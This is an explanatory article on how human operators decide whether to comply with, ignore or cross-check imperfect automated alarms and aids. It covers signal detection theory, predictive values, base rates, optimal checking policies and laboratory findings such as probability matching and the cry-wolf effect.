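# How people change their responses to an automated aid after it makes mistakes

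## What an operator decides when an aid can be wrong

An automated aid gives a person, whom researchers call the operator, a warning, a classification or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include smoke detectors, collision warnings in cars, patient monitors in hospitals and the machines that flag suspicious luggage at airports. All of them make mistakes, so the operator has to decide how far to follow the aid's output, usually repeatedly and often while doing something else. Most of what psychologists and engineers know about these decisions comes from laboratory studies of alarms. More recent experiments replace the alarm with advice from an AI system.

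*Adapting to Imperfect Automation* (Schuler and Yang, 2023) describes a simulated drone mission from the University of Michigan, in which 41 students each completed 100 ten-second trials. On one display, the student used a joystick to hold a drifting green circle over a crosshair, which stood in for steering. A second display held four photographs, one of which might contain a human figure, which counted as a threat. The student could see only one display at a time, and switching took half a second. On each trial an automated aid announced "danger" or "safe", sometimes wrongly, and the student had to decide whether to rely on it or switch displays to check the photographs. Good steering earned up to 10 points per trial. Detection earned up to 5, with less for a slow report of a threat and nothing for a wrong decision. The students were not told how often the aid was right and had to work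 it out from the feedback after each trial.

When the aid announces "danger", the student can pull the trigger to report a threat, ignore the alert, or switch to the photographs and check. The first two options let the student keep steering. The photographs always show whether there is a threat, but the circle drifts while the student looks at them. When the aid announces "safe", the student can likewise do nothing, report a threat anyway, or check the photographs.

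### Following, rejecting and checking

The field's two basic terms, compliance and reliance, come from Joachim Meyer of Ben-Gurion University. Compliance means taking the action an alarm calls for, and reliance means taking no action while the aid is silent. A spoken "safe" counts as silence because it also calls for no action. Meyer first suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and explained it more fully in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Researchers still disagree about whether compliance and reliance change independently of each other.

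Many papers on AI advice use "reliance" in a different sense, to mean following a recommendation of any kind. "Acceptance" is a less confusing word for that.

Both terms need splitting once the operator is able to look at other evidence before deciding, which is called cross-checking. When a smoke detector goes off, one person leaves the building at once and another searches for smoke first and then leaves. Both have complied, but only the first has complied blindly. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation built on the same drone task, defines the blind forms as conditional probabilities:

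- Blind compliance = P(report a threat without cross-checking | alarm)
- Blind reliance = P(report nothing and do not cross-check | silence)

For each kind of output, the shares of blind following, blind rejection and cross-checking add up to one. So a drop in blind compliance with alarms might mean that operators have started to ignore them or that they have started to check them, and these have nearly opposite implications for safety.

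Some aids give the operator no way to check their output. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give the examples of a remote smoke detector and a cockpit icing alert, where the operator can only act or not act. Where checking is possible, they expect the operator to decide in two steps. The operator first judges whether the output is good enough to follow directly or bad enough to ignore, and spends time checking only if it is neither.

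In other settings the evidence sits on the same screen as the aid's output, and a researcher cannot tell whether the operator looked at it. The researcher can then count only how often the operator agrees with the aid, which can be badly misleading. Schuler points out that an operator who reads the truth off a second display will agree more often with a better aid because that aid is right more often. Such an operator could ignore the aid and still agree with it 90% of the time if it were 90% accurate, and 60% of the time if it were 60% accurate. One way around this is to estimate how much evidence the operator needs before reporting a threat, both when the aid sounds an alarm and when it stays silent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compares those two cutoffs with the ones an ideal decision-maker would use, and treats the gap as a sign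 of too much or too little compliance or reliance.

Responses to an aid are even harder to classify in real workplaces. For *Nurses' reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit*, Bitan, Meyer and colleagues (2004) recorded alarms and treatments for almost 31 hours at a hospital in Beer Sheva, Israel. Each infant's monitor sounded about 17 times an hour. The chance that a nurse treated the infant within a minute of an alarm was only about 10%, but after an oxygen or heart-rate alarm that lasted more than five seconds, a treatment was about twice as likely as at other times. The nurses seem to have registered the alarm, judged its urgency and fitted it into work they were already doing. The choices in the drone task don't include this response, which is neither prompt compliance nor ignoring the alarm.

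### What an alarm is worth

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of decisions on noisy evidence, distinguishes four outcomes. A hit is an alarm when the threat is real, and a miss is silence when the threat is real. A false alarm is an alarm with no threat behind it, and a correct rejection is silence when there is indeed nothing there. Schuler works through an example with 100 cases, 40 of which contain a threat:

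| | Threat present | No threat | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 | 32/56 = 0.57 |
| Silence | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 | 36/44 = 0.82 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 | 68/100 = 0.68 |

The share of alarms that are true, 0.57, is the positive predictive value (PPV). The share of silences that are correct, 0.82, is the negative predictive value (NPV). The aid is right 68% of the time overall, but an operator is always responding to either an alarm or a silence, so the PPV and NPV are the relevant figures.

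The columns give a different pair of rates. The aid catches 32 of the 40 threats, a hit rate of 0.8, and sounds an alarm in 24 of the 60 harmless cases, a false-alarm rate of 0.4. Engineers usually describe a detector by these rates because they are properties of the device and its settings. The operator first gets an alarm or a silence, and finds out later, if at all, whether it was right. For that reason, Manzey and colleagues make the sensible assumption that people learn something about PPV and NPV from experience, but little about hit rates.

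PPV and NPV also depend on the base rate, meaning how often threats occur in the first place. Keep the detector exactly as it is, with its hit rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.4, and let threats become rarer. At a base rate of 10%, 100 cases contain 10 threats, of which the aid catches 8. The other 90 cases produce 36 false alarms. Now only 8 of 44 alarms are true, so PPV has dropped from 0.57 to 0.18. Silence has become more dependable, with 54 of 56 silences correct and an NPV of 0.96. Schuler ran the drone task with five groups of students whose aids differed in just this way:

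| Base rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 70% |
| 40% | 32 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 68% |
| 30% | 24 | 6 | 28 | 42 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 66% |
| 20% | 16 | 4 | 32 | 48 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 10% | 8 | 2 | 36 | 54 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 62% |

Overall accuracy barely moves down the table, from 70% to 62%, while the worth of an alarm collapses.

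Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. With hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

- PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))
- NPV = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*)

The arithmetic is easier in odds. At every base rate, an alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of a threat by *h*/*f*, which is 0.8/0.4, or 2. Odds of 40 to 60 become 80 to 60, which is a probability of 0.57, and odds of 10 to 90 become 20 to 90, which is 0.18. The alarm is equally strong evidence in both cases, but when threats are rare, it takes much stronger evidence to make one likely.

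A far better detector can also give mostly false alarms when threats are rare. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes a hypothetical airport aid that recognises 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of its alarms are true. People find this hard to work out, partly because they overlook the base rate and partly because they confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat (95%) with the chance of a threat given an alarm (16%).

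Outside the laboratory, threats are usually rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that even a sensitive collision alarm that seldom goes off at any given harmless moment will mostly go off when no crash is coming, because crashes are so uncommon. Bitan and colleagues cite an intensive care unit where 8 of 1,455 alarms signalled real danger to the patient. Experimenters raise the base rate of threats so that a one-hour session contains enough to study, which makes many laboratory alarms much more likely to be true than those on a hospital ward.

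Designers can change the mix of errors by moving the alarm threshold, the amount of evidence needed to set off the alarm. A lower threshold catches more threats but produces more false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the device and its operator as a single detection system and found that the threshold at which the device performs best on its own is not the best one for the pair. Their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator responds to alarms, and a busy operator has less time to look into each one.

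### Misuse, disuse and trust

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for two errors in using an aid. Misuse is following it too much, and disuse is following it too little or neglecting it. They attributed much of the disuse they saw to false alarms, and many of those false alarms to designers who set the threshold without considering the base rate. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both errors. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, putting the potential benefits at risk.

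Judging that an operator relies on an aid too much or too little requires a standard, and the choice of standard is less obvious than these cases suggest. Under one proposal, which Schuler attributes to Dzindolet and colleagues, trusting an aid that is less accurate than the unaided person is misuse, and distrusting one that is more accurate is disuse. This is a reasonable start, but it ignores the option of checking and how harmful each kind of error is. A bad outcome is also weak evidence of misuse or disuse. In the first table above, an operator who reports a threat at all 56 alarms will be wrong 24 times, but that could still be the best policy available, depending on the harm from false reports and missed threats.

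Trust is an attitude, whereas compliance and reliance are behaviours. Schuler, following Lee and See, defines trust as the belief that the aid will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you have something to lose. Researchers measure it with ratings. Behaviour can change even when average trust barely does. Schuler's students rated their trust on a slider after every trial. In the group with the 40% base rate, mean trust was 0.57 in the first 25 trials and 0.58 in the last 25, but blind compliance rose from 0.30 to 0.53 and the share of alarms the students checked fell from 0.65 to 0.40. Schuler notes that group means may hide individual students whose trust rose or fell.

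Averaging over a session also hides changes in how an operator responds. An operator who follows every alarm in the first half of a session and none in the second has a compliance rate of 50%, and so does one who follows every other alarm throughout. Most older studies report only the rate for the whole session, so Schuler and Yang divided their sessions into quarters.

The same goes for averages over people, which affects how researchers identify an operator's response policy, the rule for how often to follow, ignore or check the aid. Two policies come up often in this literature. Probability matching means following the aid about as often as it is right, such as complying with 70% of alarms when 70% are true. Extreme responding means giving the same response nearly every time, usually at least 90% of the time.

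In the experiment by Schuler and Yang, 70% of alarms were true, and mean blind compliance rose from 0.29 in the first quarter to 0.54 in the last. In that last quarter, 16 of the 41 students complied blindly with more than 90% of alarms, and 15 did so with fewer than 10%, either because they ignored the alarms or because they checked them. Only 10 students were in between, so most were near one extreme or the other even though the group seemed to be drifting towards matching.

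## When it pays to comply, ignore or check

An operator who has no evidence besides the alarm cannot do better than to give every alarm the same response, though this may look careless. The best policy changes if the operator can check the alarm or has even weak evidence of their own. In every case, the best policy depends on the PPV and on what the operator stands to gain or lose.

### With only the alarm to go on

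Suppose an operator hears a remote smoke detector and can only act or not act. V_hit is the value of responding to a real threat, and C_miss is the cost of ignoring one. V_CR is the value of rightly doing nothing, and C_FA is the cost of responding to a false alarm. On average, the two options are worth:

- Comply: PPV × V_hit − (1 − PPV) × C_FA
- Ignore: (1 − PPV) × V_CR − PPV × C_miss

Complying is therefore better when

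PPV > (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_hit + C_miss + V_CR + C_FA)

The stake in a real threat, *M* = V_hit + C_miss, is how much the operator gains by responding rather than holding back when the threat is real. The stake in a false alarm, *F* = V_CR + C_FA, is how much the operator gains by holding back rather than responding when there is no threat. The threshold is then *F*/(*M* + *F*), which is 0.5 when the stakes are equal.

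An operator who can't tell which alarms are true should comply with every alarm if the PPV is above the threshold and with none if it is below. Complying with only some of them gives a weighted average of the two values above, which can't exceed the larger of the two. This is why Manzey and colleagues describe extreme responding as the rational strategy in this situation.

Probability matching does worse. If the PPV is 0.7 and the stakes are equal, a matching operator complies with a random 70% of alarms and is right about 70% of those, then ignores the other 30% and is right about 30% of those. The operator is therefore right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), compared with 70% for an operator who always complies. With equal stakes, the loss peaks at 12.5 percentage points, when the PPV is 0.75 or 0.25. At a PPV of 0.9, matching gets 82% right instead of 90%.

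Matching can lead to much larger losses when the stakes are unequal. Suppose that answering a false alarm loses 1 unit, a miss loses 9, and correct decisions gain or lose nothing. The threshold is then 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, so the operator should answer every alarm if more than one in ten is true. If the PPV is 0.2, answering all 100 alarms loses 80 units, because 80 are false. An operator who matches the response rate to the PPV answers only 20, and loses 16 units on false alarms and 144 on the 16 real alarms ignored, or 160 in total. Ignoring all 100 loses 180.

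Meteorologists have a similar rule for deciding when to act on a forecast. If protection costs *C* whether or not the event happens, and being caught unprotected costs *L*, acting is cheaper on average when the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied this rule to Aesop's fable. They priced the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10) and a wolf attack at $600 (three sheep at $200), which gives a threshold of 0.1. The villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three false alarms, but at these prices they should have kept coming even if close to 90% of the boy's cries were false.

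The villagers' mistake also changes what a sensible forecaster would do. In one of Roulston and Smith's models, the share of people who comply equals the lowest probability at which the forecaster issues a warning, so a forecaster who waits for more certainty gets more compliance. When protection is very cheap, the forecaster should warn at almost any risk if people always comply, but should wait until the risk reaches about 58% if compliance follows this model. The forecaster then withholds many warnings that people who dislike false alarms would have done well to act on.

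### When the operator can check

Now let the operator pay a cost *C* to find out for certain whether the threat is real. Schuler's dissertation adviser, X. Jessie Yang, worked out the best policy for this case in a 2024 working paper, and Schuler sets out the derivation. An operator who checks always ends up with the right response, so checking is worth

PPV × V_hit + (1 − PPV) × V_CR − C

Compared with complying blindly, a check makes a difference only if the alarm is false, so it is the better choice when (1 − PPV) × *F* is greater than *C*. Compared with ignoring the alarm, it makes a difference only if the alarm is true, so PPV × *M* must also be greater than *C*. Putting the two conditions together, checking is best when

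C / (V_hit + C_miss) < PPV < 1 − C / (V_CR + C_FA)

If all four payoffs equal 1 and each check subtracts 0.5, *M* and *F* are both 2. The operator should then ignore alarms with a PPV below 0.25, check those between 0.25 and 0.75, and comply without checking above 0.75.

The range narrows as checks become more expensive:

| Cost of a check | Check if PPV is between: equal stakes (*M* = 2, *F* = 2) | Check if PPV is between: misses nine times as costly (*M* = 9, *F* = 1) |
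|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.02 and 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.06 and 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.09 and 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.55 | never |
| 1.0 | never | never |

As the cost of a check rises, the range in which checking is best narrows in each column to the threshold for an operator who cannot check, which is 0.5 for equal stakes and 0.1 for the unequal stakes. Once a check costs *MF*/(*M* + *F*) or more, the best policy is again to comply with every alarm or with none.

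Checking is most useful at that same threshold. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most often when half the alarms were true, because uncertainty is greatest there. That makes sense if missing a real problem is as bad as responding to a false alarm. But if a miss is nine times as bad, checking is most useful at a PPV of 0.1, when the operator is already 90% sure that the alarm is false.

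The same rule works for silences, with 1 − NPV (the chance of a threat despite the silence) in place of the PPV. Take the aid from Schuler's 100-case example, with a PPV of 0.57 and an NPV of 0.82, and a check that costs 0.5. With equal stakes, the operator should check the alarms and accept the silences, since a threat is present in only 18% of silences. With misses nine times as costly, the operator should instead comply with the alarms without checking them, and check the silences. Someone who is mainly afraid of missing a threat should therefore check the cases where the aid has found nothing.

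The equations support checking every alarm inside the checking range. An operator who does this acts only on the true alarms, so the compliance rate equals the PPV and the policy can easily be mistaken for probability matching. Schuler writes that the operator should comply at a rate matching the PPV in this range "and otherwise cross-check", which could instead suggest complying with some alarms unchecked and checking the rest.

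Complying with an alert without checking it can be clearly the better choice, as at a cheese factory in Israel. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an alert that one of the factory's 30 milk tanks is empty. The control-room operator responds by pressing a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a tank is empty when it still holds milk, and flushing it wastes about 5,040 shekels of milk and detergent. The operator could first climb the tank and look inside, but this takes about 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty.

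Each tank empties 4.8 times a day, so the PPV is about 0.99975. Operators often remember when they last filled a tank, and they estimated that their own judgement of whether it was empty would be right 90% of the time. Even if an operator believes the tank still has milk in it, the chance that it is empty is 0.99775. Flushing it then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for climbing up to look, so the operator should press the button despite the suspicion. The climb would be worthwhile only if the operator had evidence roughly 600 times as likely to appear when the tank is full as when it is empty.

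That calculation covers only the climb, and a cheaper check, such as a call, could change the answer. Douer and colleagues asked five people at the factory to judge an operator who had followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The shift manager had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was out of the room. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, partly because a call might have prevented the loss. With around 144 alerts a day across the factory, calling about every one would be worthwhile only if each call cost less than about 1.3 shekels. When an operator already suspects a false alert, the limit is about 11 shekels, and a quick call could plausibly cost less than that.

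When an aid gives its confidence in each case instead of a plain alarm, the operator can apply the checking range case by case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) study fact-checking with AI predictions. The best policy they find works in a similar way, automating the cases where the AI is confident and leaving the uncertain ones to people, who also see the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing beyond the benefit of automating the confident cases.

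### When the operator already has some evidence

Operators often have inconclusive evidence that they can use without any extra effort, such as a blurred image next to the alarm. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiology, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) point out that full automation may not be optimal if people have information that the AI lacks. Operators with such information must then decide how strong their own evidence has to be before they report a threat.

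Signal detection theory measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the evidence is if there is a threat than if there isn't. If *p* is the probability of a threat given the aid's output, the operator should report a threat when the likelihood ratio is above

β = (1 − p)/p × F/M

After an alarm, *p* is the PPV, and after silence it is 1 − NPV. An alarm makes a threat more likely, so the operator needs less evidence after an alarm than after silence. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this two-threshold policy in 1985 and called it the contingent criterion model, because the operator's criterion depends on whether the aid has raised an alarm. According to *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), it has become the usual account of how people combine a yes-or-no aid with their own judgement.

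In Schuler's 100 cases, the aid sounds 32 true alarms and 24 false ones. With equal stakes, the threshold after an alarm is therefore 24/32 = 0.75, so the operator should report a threat even if their own evidence leans slightly against it. After silence, there are 36 harmless cases and 8 threats, so the threshold is 36/8 = 4.5 and the operator should report a threat only if their own evidence for one is fairly strong.

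How much this helps depends on how good the operator's evidence is. The usual measure is *d′*, the distance between the average evidence from threats and from harmless cases, in standard deviations. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to a 2025 study of decision aids, gives formulas for the resulting hit and false-alarm rates. For an operator with a *d′* of 1 whose errors are independent of the aid's, they lead to these results:

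| Policy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 68% |
| Ignore the aid and use own evidence | 71% |
| Follow the aid on a random 68% of cases, otherwise use own evidence | 69% |
| Use two thresholds | 76% |

The third policy is the version of probability matching that Bartlett and McCarley use for operators who have their own evidence. In this example it does slightly worse than ignoring the aid. Using the two thresholds does better than either the aid or the operator alone, neither of which is very good.

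Under the best policy here, the operator acts on about 63% of alarms and reports a threat after about 5% of silences. The operator uses evidence to choose which alarms to act on, and makes the right decision after 70% of alarms, compared with 57% for always complying and 51% for random matching. A researcher who saw only the 63% might suspect matching, because it is close to the PPV of 57%.

When an aid is good enough, the best policy moves back towards an extreme. In an experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They used the length of a rectangle and a red or green light from a classification system to judge whether each item was defective. Forty percent of the items were defective. Students gained a point for each right decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective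 one.

Half the students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, so their *d′* was 1. The better of the two systems had a *d′* of 2.3, and 82% of its red lights were correct. By the formula above, these students should have rejected about 98% of the items with a red light, which counts as extreme responding under the usual 90% definition. Students with easier rectangles and a *d′* of 2.3 should have rejected about 87% of these items.

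The students with the hard rectangles gave their own judgement too much weight. They set their two thresholds about half as far apart as they should have, and their combined *d′* was only 2.0, lower than the system's own 2.3, which they could have matched by following every light. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found a similar pattern among 127 people. Their use of an aid fell furthest short of the best policy when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

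The two-threshold calculation can overstate how well the operator and the aid perform together if they make the same mistakes. Sorkin and Woods modelled a person and a device whose evidence is partly correlated. If both are looking at the same blurred image, a smudge that sets off the alarm may also fool the operator. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right than if they had judged independently, and the operator gains less from combining the aid's judgment with their own.

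### When an extreme policy is a mistake

Always complying is right if the PPV is above both *F*/(*M* + *F*) and 1 − *C*/*F*, and the operator's own evidence is too weak to overturn an alarm. Never complying is right if the PPV is below both *F*/(*M* + *F*) and *C*/*M*, and the operator's own evidence is too weak to confirm an alarm. If checking is impossible, the only threshold that matters is *F*/(*M* + *F*). Operators may not know these values, which can change.

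An operator who is unsure of the PPV can use their best average estimate for a single decision, because the value of each option rises or falls in a straight line with the PPV. Someone who thinks the PPV is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 should act as if it were 0.7. Uncertainty is much less of a problem than an estimate that is consistently too high or too low, for example because the operator has confused the PPV with the hit rate.

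Reliability can also change without any change in the aid, because the PPV falls as threats become rarer. With equal stakes and no way to check, the operator should comply with every alarm from Schuler's detector when 40% of cases contain a threat, but ignore every alarm when only 10% do. An operator who kept complying after such a drop would be wrong about most alarms. *Automation reliability and decision strategy*, which models how people search for information, also concludes that changing strategy makes sense as reliability changes.

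Low PPV alone doesn't justify ignoring alarms, because missing a real problem is rarely just as bad as responding to a false alarm. In the hypothetical airport example, only 16% of the aid's alarms are true. Even if staff had no way to check, they should respond to every alarm if *M* is more than about five times *F*. They can also open the bag, which is a small burden compared with letting a weapon through. Ignoring every alarm would be a bad policy, even though it would be the correct response to 84% of them.

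The payoffs can change from hour to hour. Checking delays more work when the operator is busy, so it may be sensible to check less then. The operator's payoffs may also differ from the employer's. The cheese factory does not fine operators for flushing a full tank, but the mistake damages their reputation with managers and colleagues. An operator who worries about blame might climb the tank to check more often than is good for the factory. Even output that is right 99.9% of the time is worth checking when the harm from one wrong action could outweigh the effort of a thousand checks, as it may with some AI agents.

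Checks are often imperfect as well. In the earlier case where every payoff is 1 and a check subtracts 0.5, the checking range shrinks from 0.25–0.75 to 0.35–0.65 if the check is right only 90% of the time. If it is right 75% of the time, checking is never worthwhile. Some checks are worse than their usual accuracy suggests because they repeat the aid's error. An operator at the cheese factory who looks at the control-room display again will see the same faulty reading.

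The derivation also includes only a check's benefit in the current case. An operator who will use the same aid many more times can check to learn how reliable it is, so a check that isn't worthwhile for the current case may still be worth making for its benefit in later ones.

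## The strategies people adopt

After many false alarms, people often ignore later alarms or respond to them slowly. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Responses can slow abruptly as the share of true alarms falls. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, most responses were quick when at least 39% of the alarms were true, but slow when only 25% were.

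In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding coordination task while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an insistent one. About 90% of the students answered some alarms and ignored others, at rates that roughly matched the share of true alarms. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none.

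That 90% probably overstates how many people match. The two groups add up to everyone, which suggests that anyone who was not all-or-none counted as a matcher, and Manzey and colleagues note that these students tended to answer more alarms than matching would predict. Some people may also have had a sensible reason to mix their responses, because the alarms differed in urgency. Someone who answers the red alarms and ignores the green ones will have an intermediate response rate without matching. But Bliss (1993) found in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the paper, that urgency changed response rates only modestly, so it can explain only a small part of the result.

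In 2003, Bliss reviewed seven of his own earlier studies. Extreme responding occurred in 0–12% of participants when they could check the alarms, but in up to 52% when they could not. All the alarms in the review had a PPV between 0.50 and 0.75. Alarms outside the laboratory often have a much lower PPV, and Manzey and colleagues designed their experiments partly to cover this lower range.

### An average that few people follow

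Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students in total. Each student operated a simulated chemical plant and had two tasks. One was to order chemicals by subtracting one number from another within 15 seconds. The other was to check the quality of the finished product. Containers of it arrived every few seconds, and a red or green light indicated whether the contents were faulty. The student could send a container back for rework or let it pass.

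The detector that controlled the lights had the same hit rate (0.8) and false-alarm rate (0.4) as the one in Schuler's example. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, ranging from 5% to 81%, which gave PPVs of about 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Students earned two points for a right decision about a container, lost two for a wrong one, and earned 1.5 points for each correct order. They practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the experimenters then told them exactly how often the lights were right and wrong.

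In the first experiment, 56 students could not check the lights. Their average response rates looked like near-perfect matching for PPVs up to 0.5, but 35 of the 56 were extreme responders.

A group's average response rate can match the PPV of its alarms even when no individual's does. Suppose ten operators face alarms with a PPV of 0.3, and three of them answer every alarm while seven answer none. The group answers 30% of alarms, as it would if all ten were matching. The share of correct decisions is also the same in both cases. The three who always answer are right 30% of the time and the seven who never answer are right 70% of the time, for an average of 58%. Ten people who each answered a random 30% of alarms would also be right 58% of the time. Researchers therefore have to look at each operator's responses to tell the two cases apart.

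The real groups were less tidy than this. Among the 35 students with PPVs of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, another 16 were somewhere in between, and three answered nearly everything:

| PPV | Ignored at least 90% | In between (their average response rate) | Answered at least 90% | Implied group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 (0.20) | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 (0.47) | 1 | 0.30 |
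| 0.5 | 4 | 7 (0.66) | 1 | 0.47 |

The counts for each group are derived from the sample sizes of the paper's statistical tests. The group averages are calculated on the assumption that the extreme students answered either all alarms or none.

The average response rates are very close to the PPV, but mostly by coincidence. The students in between answered more alarms than they would have if they were matching the PPV, and the students who ignored nearly every alarm lowered the average. At a PPV of 0.1, the one student who answered almost every alarm accounts for more than half of the group's average. The response rate of the students in between was statistically indistinguishable from the PPV only at a PPV of 0.3, and with five people, the test was unlikely to detect any but a large difference.

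When 70% or 90% of alarms were correct (PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9), 16 of the 21 students answered nearly every alarm, which was the best policy. The other five, all at a PPV of 0.7, answered only some alarms.

The same data can easily support the opposite reading. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), Wiczorek and Manzey analysed group averages from what appear to be the same 56 students and described the responses to the less reliable alarms as a kind of probability matching. The counts of individual students that Manzey and colleagues published four years later show that about half of the students concerned were doing something else.

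Averages hide differences in how much people use an AI's help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts who marked arousal events in medical recordings with help from an AI. The experts adopted a median of about 46% of the AI's signal, but individuals ranged from 10% to 78%.

### What changes when people can check

For their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues recruited 80 new students and let them check any container. To check one, a student opened a menu, selected the container and waited for an image of its heat distribution, which was always accurate. This took about eight seconds, during which the student could not order chemicals.

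The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. At PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, none of the 32 students ignored 90% of alarms, and only two ignored more than half in the second block of trials. They checked the alarms instead, even when nine in ten were false. Checking declined only at high PPVs, contrary to what Manzey and colleagues had expected. At 0.9, blind compliance became the most common response, but only about five of the 16 students complied blindly with nearly every alarm. The others did so with 23% to 82% of alarms and generally checked the rest.

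As a result, students made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when 10% were true (a PPV of 0.1), but to only 87% when 90% were true (a PPV of 0.9). The second group would have got 90% right by complying with every alarm without checking.

Manzey and colleagues describe the behaviour at low PPVs as "over-checking", and a rough calculation supports them. At a PPV of 0.1, 100 containers set off about 42 alarms, of which only four were true. Checking all 42 instead of ignoring them could correct at most four decisions, for a gain of 16 points. Students with PPVs of 0.5 or less sent about 14 fewer orders per block than students who could not check, and so lost about 21 points. That loss comes from comparing different students and is an average over three groups, so the loss at 0.1 may have been smaller or larger. If missing a faulty container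 had carried a penalty several times as large as reworking a good one, the same amount of checking would have been sensible.

In the third experiment, checks took longer, about 14 seconds each, because the 60 students had to look at the pressure as well as the temperature. They checked slightly less often at every PPV, but the pattern stayed the same. Only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

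A heavier workload had more effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to replace the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order, which took at least 40 seconds each time. They now complied blindly with most alarms at a PPV of 0.7 as well as at 0.9. At 0.1, three of the 12 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, so the cry-wolf effect returned for some people even though they could check the alarms. Checking was still the most common response at 0.3 and 0.5.

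The extra task mattered more than the slower check, which is odd because both changes seem to have increased the points students gave up by checking by about the same proportion. The slower check took 1.75 times as long. With the coolant task, students earned almost 1.8 times as many points per block from their other work, so they would have given up almost 1.8 times as many points during an eight-second check. An operator who weighed up the points should have reacted similarly to both changes. More likely, the students responded to the strain of doing three tasks at once, though with only 12 people in each group, chance may also have contributed.

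If operators can check an alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend making the check easy and keeping the workload moderate. If operators can't check it and its PPV is above 0.5, Manzey and colleagues would automate the response, because people comply with nearly every such alarm anyway. If an alarm that can't be checked has a lower PPV and misses are dangerous, they would require operators to respond every time, as airlines already do with the system that warns pilots of a collision with another aircraft.

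These numbers may not carry over to a real plant. Complying with an alarm took a couple of clicks, whereas a real response can involve a lot of work, so Manzey and colleagues may have overestimated blind compliance at high PPVs. The checks were also infallible, and it is unclear how much people would keep checking alarms that were mostly false if the check itself left them unsure.

### Why people match or over-respond

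In the first experiment, mixing responses lowered students' expected scores at every PPV except 0.5, yet some students did it at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 as well.

Manzey and colleagues think these students were reluctant to simply ignore alarms. An operator who ignores every alarm misses every fault the system detects, which may feel irresponsible even when it earns the most points. This would explain why the students in between answered too many alarms rather than too few. It also fits the checking experiments, where students accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but went to some trouble to avoid a 10% risk of passing a faulty one. Both errors lost two points, but the students were playing operators in a chemical plant, so a missed fault may have seemed worse to them.

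A second possibility is that people find it easier to forgive an error made by following the aid than one made by disregarding it. Manzey and colleagues compare this to the "action bias" that Bar-Eli and colleagues described in football goalkeepers facing penalties.

Responses to the green lights help separate these two explanations. In the group with the most faulty containers, a green light was wrong 59% of the time, so the best policy was to rework every container regardless of the light. Students who mainly feared missing a fault should have found that easy, but only two of the ten did it. The other eight did not rework at least some of the containers with green lights, which looks more like deference to the aid than fear of missing a fault. However, ten students is a small group, and people may simply be slower to act when nothing prompts them to.

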